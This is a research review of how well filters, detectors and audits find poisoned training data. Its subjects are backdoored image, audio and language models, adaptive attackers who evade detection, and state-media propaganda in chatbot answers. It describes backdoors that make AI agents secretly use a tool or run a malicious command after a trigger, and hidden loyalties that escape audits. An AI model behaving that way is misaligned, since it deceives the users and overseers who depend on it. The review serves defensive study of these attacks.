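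| Filter and condition | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| New filter, quiet clap | 99.72% | 5.50% |
| New filter, louder clap | 0.02% | 5.83% |
| New filter, no poison | None present | 5.45% |
| Activation clustering, quiet clap | 4.23% | 24.39% |
| Spectral signatures, quiet clap | 70.27% | 43.29% |

Activation clustering removed clean recordings at nearly six times the rate of poisoned ones. The new filter did far better with the quiet clap, but found almost nothing when the clap was five times as loud. The loud clap may have made the poisoned recordings so similar that they formed their own groups, in which "left" was the most common label. If so, the filter missed them because close similarity can hide poison from a detector that relies on disagreement between neighbours.

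Even a very high detection rate may not stop an attack. Thebaud and colleagues also simulated filters that missed a chosen number of the 5,400 poisoned recordings, and found that the attack's success rate rose sharply once a few dozen remained. A filter that removed 99% would leave 54. Recognition accuracy on the test set barely changed over the same range, so it was a poor indicator of whether the attack still worked.

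### Adapting to the filter

Most of these detection rates come from attacks designed without the detector in mind. Koh and colleagues showed, with their attacks on data sanitisation, that such rates may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the detector. They still saw plenty of room to improve defences and give them a firmer theoretical basis.

Zeng and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full knowledge of META-SIFT and the training data. The attacker added noise to the poisoned pictures to make them score as clean, but the 1,000 pictures that META-SIFT selected still contained no poison. However, the noise itself cut the success rate of Narcissus, one of the three attacks, from 100% to below 10%. The test is more convincing for BadNets, which still worked about 90% of the time when the developer used no filter.

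Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ask which properties an attacker cannot hide without weakening the attack. They propose that a small set of poisoned examples must have a strong combined influence on training. Let ΔJ be the increase in the behaviour the attacker wants, and suppose that the attack succeeds if ΔJ is at least κ. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, they approximate the increase as

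ΔJ = R + ε × (the sum of I(z) over all shared patterns z).

Here I(z) is the contribution of the poisoned examples that share the pattern z, such as a trigger or an association between two concepts. R covers interactions and anything else the approximation leaves out. If R is smaller in size than κ and there are m shared patterns, at least one pattern must contribute

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|)/(εm).

For example, suppose an attack requires an increase of 0.5, R is 0.1, and there are two shared patterns. If 5% of the data is poisoned, at least one pattern must contribute 4 or more. If only 0.5% is poisoned, the minimum rises to 40. As with the shifted averages in robust statistics, a smaller group must have a stronger effect per record. But the bound also falls as the number of shared patterns, m, grows, so an attacker might be able to spread the influence over many patterns.

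The defender cannot measure this influence directly before training, because that would require knowing which examples are poisoned and how the finished model responds to them. TraceGuard, which filters pictures paired with text, uses six indirect measurements, including how often a phrase recurs, whether similar pictures have similar captions, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption more like the captions of similar pictures. It ranks the pairs in several ways, looks for pairs near the top of more than one ranking, and uses the data to set how many to remove.

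Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. At those rates, it would remove about 590 poisoned pairs and 5,400 clean ones from a collection of 100,000 pairs, 600 of them poisoned. The competing filter with the highest detection rate removed an average of 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data.

Li and colleagues also tested a common quality filter that discards pictures that don't match their captions well. It removed at least 96% of the poison in five settings but none in two others, and averaged 37%. Ordinary cleaning can therefore catch some poison by accident, but a developer can't rely on it against an attacker who writes plausible captions.

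TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the poison it missed was again enough for the attack to succeed 94% of the time. In a separate test, removing every poisoned pair reduced the attack's success rate to under 2%.

Tests with adaptive attackers gave mixed support to the idea that influence is hard to hide. When the attacker altered both the pictures and the captions in an attack called BadCLIP++, TraceGuard's detection rate fell from 100% to 1% in one test. But the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 87% to 8%, so avoiding detection had made the attack mostly ineffective.

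A different attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, gave the opposite result. Using two alternative wordings reduced the detection rate from 100% to 13%. Without a filter, the altered attack succeeded 34% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the original. The results varied widely between training runs, but there was no clear sign that evasion had weakened the attack. After filtering, the altered attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with under 2% for the original. The attack may still have needed strong influence to work, but TraceGuard's indirect measurements no longer detected it.

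Detection also depended on conditions unrelated to evasion. Replacing the network that represents pictures and text with a closely related one reduced the detection rate for BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%. When the same attack poisoned different shares of the data, TraceGuard missed every poisoned pair at all four rates tested below 5%, but still removed a tenth of the data. The best methods in the previous section found between 67% and 95% of label errors, so the results for poison are less predictable, though sometimes better.

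TraceGuard also removes data from collections that contain no poison. It discarded 5% to 10% of three clean collections and 20% of a clean mixture from four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of one source's pairs and 6% of another's. An honest supplier could therefore lose much of its material because its pictures or captions are unusual. Li and colleagues warn against treating removal as proof of malicious intent.

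## How well poison is found in text for language models

Poison made up at least 1% of most of the image and audio datasets discussed so far. In the text used to train language models, it can be thousands of times scarcer and still work. A detector then has to find very little poison in a large amount of clean text, some of which it may wrongly flag.

### How many documents an attack needs

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of the available computing power, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The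 poisoned documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. If the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

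Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls some share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length used here, whereas 250 documents make up 0.00016% of its training text. This model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not weaken the poison's effect. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

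The figure of 250 applies to a backdoor that does little harm, and more complex behaviour seems to need more poison. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use one of its tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used fewer than 900 examples to teach a model to declare its love for a politician after a fixed phrase. Teaching it to encourage extreme acts on that politician's behalf, but only with users who already held extreme views, took about 60,000 conversations and worked 70% of the time.

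Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the trigger still made the agent run a malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on up to 93% of test requests.

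That result took about 500,000 poisoned documents and a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests. With a rare string as the trigger, the average fell to 10.5%, and a single run with 2,500 documents succeeded on 1.4% of requests. A small number of documents can therefore plant some behaviour, but the evidence that 250 are enough is limited to simple behaviour.

The number of poisoned documents is also an incomplete measure of the danger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that a few poisoned examples that fail to plant a backdoor by themselves can succeed once someone mixes in clean examples of the same task. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model cannot learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger, but it can when clean examples without the trigger are added. A reviewer who judges each example separately may therefore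 underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

Larger models also seem to learn faster from bad data of either kind. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were bad. One dataset contained harmful answers. Another contained one-sided answers about Joe Biden, to represent a news collection that is biased by accident. The larger models learned significantly more from both. The trend was the same for a backdoor in computer code, but too weak to rule out chance. In the Gemma-2 series, larger models seemed to learn less.

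In the same study, OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which checks some models after customers train them, disabled both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after they were trained on the harmful answers. After they were trained on the slanted answers, it disabled GPT-4o mini but allowed GPT-4o, which had become almost as biased as the test could measure. The deliberate fault was easier to catch in this small comparison, probably because the service was looking for harmful behaviour and one-sided politics is less obviously harmful.

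### Searching a billion documents

If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a filter that flags 99% of bad documents and 1% of good ones will flag about 248 of the poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, or about 40,000 clean documents for each poisoned one. If instead 10% of the documents are unreliable, the same filter will flag 99 million unreliable documents and 9 million good ones, so about 92% of its flags will be correct.

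If π is the share of documents that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If only 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in four million for half of the flags to be right.

Checking 10 million flagged documents by hand would be too expensive, since at a minute each it would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. But the developer could delete them all unread. This would remove 1% of the corpus, much less than quality filters already do, and would leave two or three poisoned documents, too few for the gibberish backdoor. An attacker who knew the detection rate would have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past the filter. Because poisoned documents are so rare, it is very hard to establish whether anyone has attacked, but a filter can still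 protect the model if its detection rate really is that high.

Lamerton and Roger observed the effect of scarcity on a small scale. They mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were.

| Share of poison in the mixture | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
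|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

There were two false alarms each time, so precision fell only because there was less poison to find. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a sample of 100, but at the same rate, a billion documents would produce 20 million false alarms. A sample from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the top rating probably also missed more than half of them, even though their content was openly extreme.

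### What ordinary web filters do to poison

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often developers' ordinary quality filters remove poison that an attacker posts in the comment sections of other people's websites. The researchers worked with saved copies of pages rather than live sites.

1. They looked for comments on about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found them on 3.4%.
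2. They replaced those comments with poison and extracted the text of each page. The poison survived this step 71.9% of the time.
3. They applied the filters that a leading open project uses for badly formed text, language and quality. Of the pages whose extracted text contained poison, 5.5% passed.

Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, the estimated chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. The true chance may be lower, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account, and the simulation did not include websites' own spam defences. Poison in advertisements would not reach the training data, because the text that crawlers extract doesn't include advertisements.

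The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages (a pass rate of 5.5%), but they also removed 92.8% of the pages that still had their natural comments. As a poison detector, they would therefore be hardly better than discarding pages at random. The filters judge whole pages, and the average planted comment had fewer than 40 words.

Some poison passes quality filters more easily than ordinary text does. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested material from Poison Fountain, a project that offers corrupted text to AI companies' web crawlers. A quality classifier from another open project kept 42.6% of this material but only 11.2% of raw English web pages. Filtering with that classifier would make the poison almost four times as common relative to ordinary pages.

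*Anti-AI in the Wild* also compares the poison from three published attacks with matching clean text. After filtering, the survival rates of the two never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One of the attacks used a rare word as its trigger, which should be easy to catch. A filter that removes high-perplexity text lowered that poison's survival rate by 3.4 points, but the published pipelines for preparing training data don't include that filter.

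### What rewriting and later training remove

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which can remove poison without anyone detecting it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes an experiment that planted several kinds of poison in web pages and had a model rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

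| What the researchers planted | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | 65.3% |

At a survival rate of 1.2%, an attacker would need to get more than 20,000 gibberish documents into the corpus for 250 to remain. Most of the planted claims survived, because they were already fluent prose with a clear meaning, which a faithful rewrite should preserve. In honest text, rewriting would likewise tidy up a garbled page and keep an outdated figure.

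The researchers then tested whether such claims change a model. They trained models of five sizes on text that included a small share of claims in favour of Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful answers (instruction tuning). The table shows how many percentage points more often the models preferred the favoured company than a model of the same size trained without poison.

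| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the larger dose shifted preferences by about 20 points at every model size. The smaller dose had more effect on larger models, perhaps because they were trained on more text. The same share of poison amounted to 20 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest. Tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift from the larger dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In some cases one or two points remained, which could be chance,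 since the experiment used only three pairs of companies.

The poison in the table imitated a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily recognise. When the researchers removed the labels, the poison was less conspicuous and its effect before tuning was almost as strong, but after tuning the effect disappeared in the two largest models.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their agents. Their backdoor worked more often in larger models, with success rising from 13% at 600 million parameters to 93% at 4 billion, and it survived several stages of clean training. Poison written as ordinary prose also worked better than a more conspicuous version. They argue that it would also be harder to filter out, which is plausible, but they did not test it against a filter. The two studies planted different things, a mild preference and a fixed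 command, and both used models far smaller than commercial ones. Neither shows how well planted claims would work in the largest models.

### Detectors designed to find poison

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a capable language model to read every example, so detection should work best there. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) first tested their filters on an overt backdoor, in which poisoned examples contained a made-up word. One filter compares how often each word appears with its frequency in normal data. The other has a language model look for suspicious themes in a sample of the data and then remove every example that fits them. Both found 100% of the poison, with false alarm rates of 0% and 6%.

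They then tried the filters on a faint bias carried by short, correct answers to everyday requests, such as explaining a technical term. None of the answers openly mentioned the person, country or religion that the bias favoured. Each filter had a basic version and an informed version. The informed word filter could compare the data with a clean copy of the same dataset, and the informed judge had a full description of the attack and its subject.

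| Filter | Bias for Catholicism | Bias for Ronald Reagan | Bias for Stalin | Bias for the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter, basic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word filter, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Model judge, basic | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Model judge, informed | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

These detection rates, all below 6%, are no better than chance. The basic word filter flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, close to the share of poison it flagged. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of the clean answers, a larger share than it flagged in any of the biased datasets.

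Filtering therefore did little to stop the bias. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each filtered dataset and asked it 50 times, in different wordings, to name its favourite leader, country or religion. After they removed a random tenth of the data, the model named the favoured subject 33% to 80% of the time, depending on the subject. After the informed judge filtered the data, it did so 22% to 66% of the time. Having another model rewrite every answer lowered the range further, to between 8% and 60%, but did not reliably remove the bias. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped one of the four attacks on a smaller model.

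Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed, but they had little chance of working. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset carried the bias, so there was no unusual minority to find, just as there is none when every record shares the same shift. A defender would need clean data from elsewhere for comparison, and the informed word filter failed even with such data.

The attack also depends on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. With the same kind of requests, 2,000 biased answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A contractor might well supply two fifths of a fine-tuning dataset, as might another company's model if the developer uses it to write training answers, but someone who posts text on the web could never supply that share of a pretraining corpus. The results therefore bear more on trust in suppliers than on the open web.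 They are also limited to short answers, and Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers could see a pattern that the software missed.

Poison that makes up a small part of a fine-tuning dataset can be hard to find too. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a company that trains a model on questions and answers from its users. A dishonest user contributes examples that make the model more likely to repeat other users' questions. In one model, 50 such examples raised the share of questions leaked almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%.

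Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones and tested three detectors of unusual text, each on the questions, on the answers and on both together. Five of these nine combinations found no poison at all. The best, which looked only at the answers, had a detection rate of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%. The F1 score combines these into a single number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) = 0.378.

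Random flagging would have a precision of about 2%, so this detector did better than chance, though it missed most of the poison. A language model that judged the quality and safety of each example found only 4.1% of the poison, with a precision of 1.7%, no better than chance. Every poisoned example was a sensible mathematics question with nothing false or harmful in it, so there was no quality or safety problem to detect.

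### Questioning the trained model

When filters fail, a developer can still question the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, with mixed results. First, they asked models directly about their preferences and used a second model to judge whether something was off. It flagged 100% of the evaluations of biased models, but also 30% of those of a clean one. Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to interview another, gave the biased and clean models similar scores. The third method, in which the auditor writes the start of a revealing sentence and lets the model finish it, worked only some of the time.

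The researchers also made versions in which the bias appeared only after a trigger. Direct questions and unfinished sentences were much less effective at revealing it. Similarly, auditors using five methods of questioning never exposed the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models when they did not know which politician was involved. Reading the training data was a better defence against that attack than questioning the model, because the poisoned conversations were openly extreme. For the faint bias, questioning worked better and revealed something that no filter had found.

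### Poison and ordinary bad text compared

The table pairs each kind of text poison with the honest defect it most resembles. The judgements are approximate because almost none of these studies ran the same detector on both.

| Poison | Closest honest defect | Which is easier to find |
|---|---|---|
| A strange trigger word in a fine-tuning dataset | Scattered typing errors | The poison, because the word keeps recurring |
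| A strange trigger word in a web corpus | Garbled pages | The garbled pages, because the whole page looks wrong |
| Openly extreme or harmful conversations | An isolated false statement | The poison, because recognising it takes no special knowledge |
| Well-written false or one-sided claims | The same claims made sincerely | Neither, if the words are the same |
| A faint bias spread over innocent answers | Low-quality answers | The low-quality answers, by a wide margin |
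| Sensible questions that make a model leak data | Low-quality questions | The low-quality questions, since the poison has no visible fault |

Premise 1 holds best for a strange trigger word, which must recur to work, but a defender can find it easily only in a dataset small enough to search closely. Premise 3 holds for openly extreme material but not for other poison, which reads as well as good text or better. Planted claims are the hardest case for any filter because an attacker can copy a sincere supporter's words exactly.

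## Slanted data and propaganda, where only intent differs

Suppose a farmer writes a sincere blog post in favour of a new dam. A public relations firm working for the dam's builder then republishes it on another website, hoping that language models trained on it will favour the dam. The farmer's post is slanted data and the firm's copy is poison, even though the texts are identical. A detector that uses only the text must give both the same score, so it will flag paid copies as often as sincere ones.

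Evidence of intent has to come from outside the article, such as from the site's ownership, the date the page appeared, other pages that appeared with it, or an admission. Suppose firms paid for one in a thousand of the articles that read like this one. Rereading the article cannot improve on that estimate. But if half of all paid articles appear in a burst of new pages, and only 1% of sincere ones do, then appearing in a burst multiplies the odds of payment by 50. The probability rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and a second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 71%. In practice such signs are not fully independent, so the second usually adds less.

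Premise 3, that poison looks wrong to a reader while slant looks ordinary, therefore fails completely in this case. Neither text is easier to flag. Training on either has the same effect, so a developer who thinks the article is misleading has the same reason to remove both. The paid copy is easier to catch only because someone could discover the scheme behind it.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that produces no original articles, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A web crawl may therefore contain both a state broadcaster's article, written for human readers, and a copy that somebody posted mainly for machines.

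### State media in training data

Much of what researchers know about slanted training data comes from work on state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese articles. Most were newspaper articles that followed a government script, and the rest came from an app that circulates officially approved content. They then searched for overlapping text in 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched.

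Waight and colleagues measured the effect of such text by further training a 13-billion-parameter model on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers, where 50% would mean no change. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

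Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so the evidence about them is less direct. The models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of a set of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, which suggests that some of this media had passed the developers' filters. Waight and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which language each prompt was in, and 75% of the time they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's government. On questions about other subjects, they picked that answer about half the time.

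The same pattern appeared across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. The correlation could have other causes, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. The training experiment makes their explanation more credible because they controlled the model's training data.

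The researchers compare the mechanism to data poisoning, but add that it "does not necessarily require intent". Governments wrote this material to persuade people, and the researchers believe that its influence on models has so far been unintentional. If so, the material is slanted data, and it changed what models tell users without anyone attacking the models.

A dataset can also become more slanted because other text disappears. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state-funded and state-run news outlets in a large set of filtered web crawls. They separated independent outlets, such as the BBC, from those whose editorial line the state controls, such as Russia's RT. The first two rows below give their figures for English, and the other two follow by multiplication.

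| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets as a share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets as a share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets as a share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The jump from 39% to 93% happened mainly because independent outlets almost vanished from the corpus, though it looks like a flood of propaganda. The number of controlled pages more than doubled in 2016, but controlled outlets gained little as a share of the corpus over the whole period. Independent outlets have fallen steeply since 2024, probably because publishers began to block web crawlers. Inspecting the remaining pages would not reveal this, because the slant comes from missing text.

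State media also complicates premise 4, that poison comes from few sources and slant from many. Li and colleagues list only 640 state media outlets in 173 countries, few enough for a developer to exclude by name. But their text spreads to other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news domain, so blocking those domains would have left about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million documents.

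### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports this result along with an earlier finding by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI rather than human readers. That aim is inferred, partly from the lack of readers. The Decoder reports that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Danshyna's *Don't ask ChatGPT* reports that the whole network published 3.6 million articles in a year.

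Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that the network had manipulated the chatbots. Their alternative explanation was data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search turns up whatever poor sources exist. They repeatedly put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

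They reasoned that successful manipulation would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts. Nearly all 34 came from very narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had never mentioned. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

Later audits produced very different failure rates. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the British think tank Demos of 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian group under EU sanctions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

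| Audit | What the questions concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False stories spread by Pravda | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Claims spread by Pravda, both well known and obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | Recent false stories from three governments or their allies | About 25% did not clearly debunk the story |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned group | About 17% supported the claim |
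| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |

Much of the variation probably comes from the choice of questions and from what each audit counted as a failure. GDI's 70% includes answers that named the Russian source and warned about it. The figure falls to about 34% for one of the two models it tested and 20% for the other if only answers that presented the claim as true are counted. Google objected to NPR's test on similar grounds, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that such queries are rare.

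GDI's result fits the data-void explanation, but it doesn't rule out manipulation by the Pravda network. Publishing thousands of articles on a subject that nobody else covers is an effective way to exploit a void, and Alyukov and colleagues mention that people can create voids on purpose. Manipulation and poor coverage may both have contributed to the same wrong answer.

Evidence from Latvia fits neither explanation well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave about the country's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the others led to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most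 common on well-documented topics, where plenty of other sources existed. The rate didn't rise before the vote, so the researchers attribute it to how the assistants select sources, not to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely disclosed a source's ties to a state.

### Learned in training or read from a search

The audits by NPR, GDI, and Alyukov and colleagues and the Latvian study all tested chatbots that could search the web. These chatbots fetch pages when a user asks a question and add them to the model's input. A false page can therefore affect the answer without changing the model, and the effect ends when the search stops returning the page. Reports often fail to distinguish this from a change to the model itself. In Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a writer describes inventing a hot-dog-eating contest for tech journalists on a personal website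 and finding chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain and release their models that quickly, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching.

It is unknown whether Pravda has changed any model through training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, an archive used to build many training datasets. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab then tested for memorised text by giving a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the first sentence of an article to continue. The test could not settle the question for Pravda because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

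The method did work on older material. The model completed an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in a covert Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The archive had stored empty pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, because its crawler does not run the scripts that load their text.

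DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". This is true in that the data contains propaganda, but a model that can complete an article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about its subject. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, but those documents trained the model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, not to assert a false claim.

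Developers can block a site from live search, but the claim may still appear in answers. GDI gave one model a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites turned up in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers agreeing with the disputed claim did not clearly change, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Similarly, The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began to cite the network's posts on a Russian social media platform.

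### Campaigns that announce themselves

Some people now poison data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text, much of it computer code with logic errors. Futurism quotes the project as saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that the study by Souly and colleagues inspired the organisers, and that the article's anonymous source works for a large American technology company.

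The study that inspired the project may not apply to it, because the study's documents relied on a trigger. Faulty code without a trigger competes with all the correct code in the corpus. A quality classifier in *Anti-AI in the Wild* kept an unusually large share of the project's text, so some of it could survive filtering. But Futurism could not say how many sites had joined or whether companies could easily filter the material out, and nobody has reported that it made a model worse.

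AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with similar aims, which started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after the vice president bit him. For a while, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo told users who asked that Trump was dead. Benchmark.pl's *AI dało się nabrać. Fake z Reddita "uśmiercił" Trumpa* (2026) reported the error on July 6, within a month of the supposed death, which suggests that the false claim came from live search rather than training. The error has apparently since been corrected.

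The rabies story also counts against premise 3, or at least against its usefulness. Hardly any human reader would have believed the post, which claimed the bite would bring superpowers, but the software repeated the post's main claim as fact. Text that looks wrong to a person is easy to catch only if a person, or software with similar judgement, checks it.

Open campaigns are easier to trace because they state their purpose, which is evidence that the identical articles lacked. Poison Fountain also gives its material to anyone who follows the links, so a developer can collect samples to train a detector on and addresses to block. However, website owners can add the links without telling anyone. Open admission doesn't always settle intent either, since Reddit has left the rabies community alone on the ground that it is "clearly satire".

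Covert campaigns offer much less. Koebler (2026) found in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had spammed a biohacking forum on Reddit to influence what chatbots recommend. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* describes a site that mixes China-friendly articles with stories about journalism. The piece's author suspects that the journalism stories are there to attract links from reporters, so that language models will trust the China-friendly articles, but admits this may be wrong.

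The known campaigns are therefore weak evidence of how often developers or researchers catch such campaigns. Some were public from the start, and nobody can count those still hidden.

### Signs of coordination

Investigators can look for copied wording. Waight and colleagues broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the sequences. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of two documents is

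number of shared sequences / √(n₁ × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sequences in each. The researchers counted a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. If an article has 400 sequences, a web page has 900 and they share 150, the similarity is 150/600, or 0.25. The threshold is low because web pages also contain menus, advertisements and other text.

This method finds copied text but doesn't show why someone copied it. Newspapers reprint agency reports, and activists paste a charity's appeal into their own blogs. The method also misses thorough paraphrase, since changing every fifth word breaks every sequence. Waight and colleagues could identify state-scripted text partly because they already had a collection of it for comparison, which a developer facing an unknown campaign would not have.

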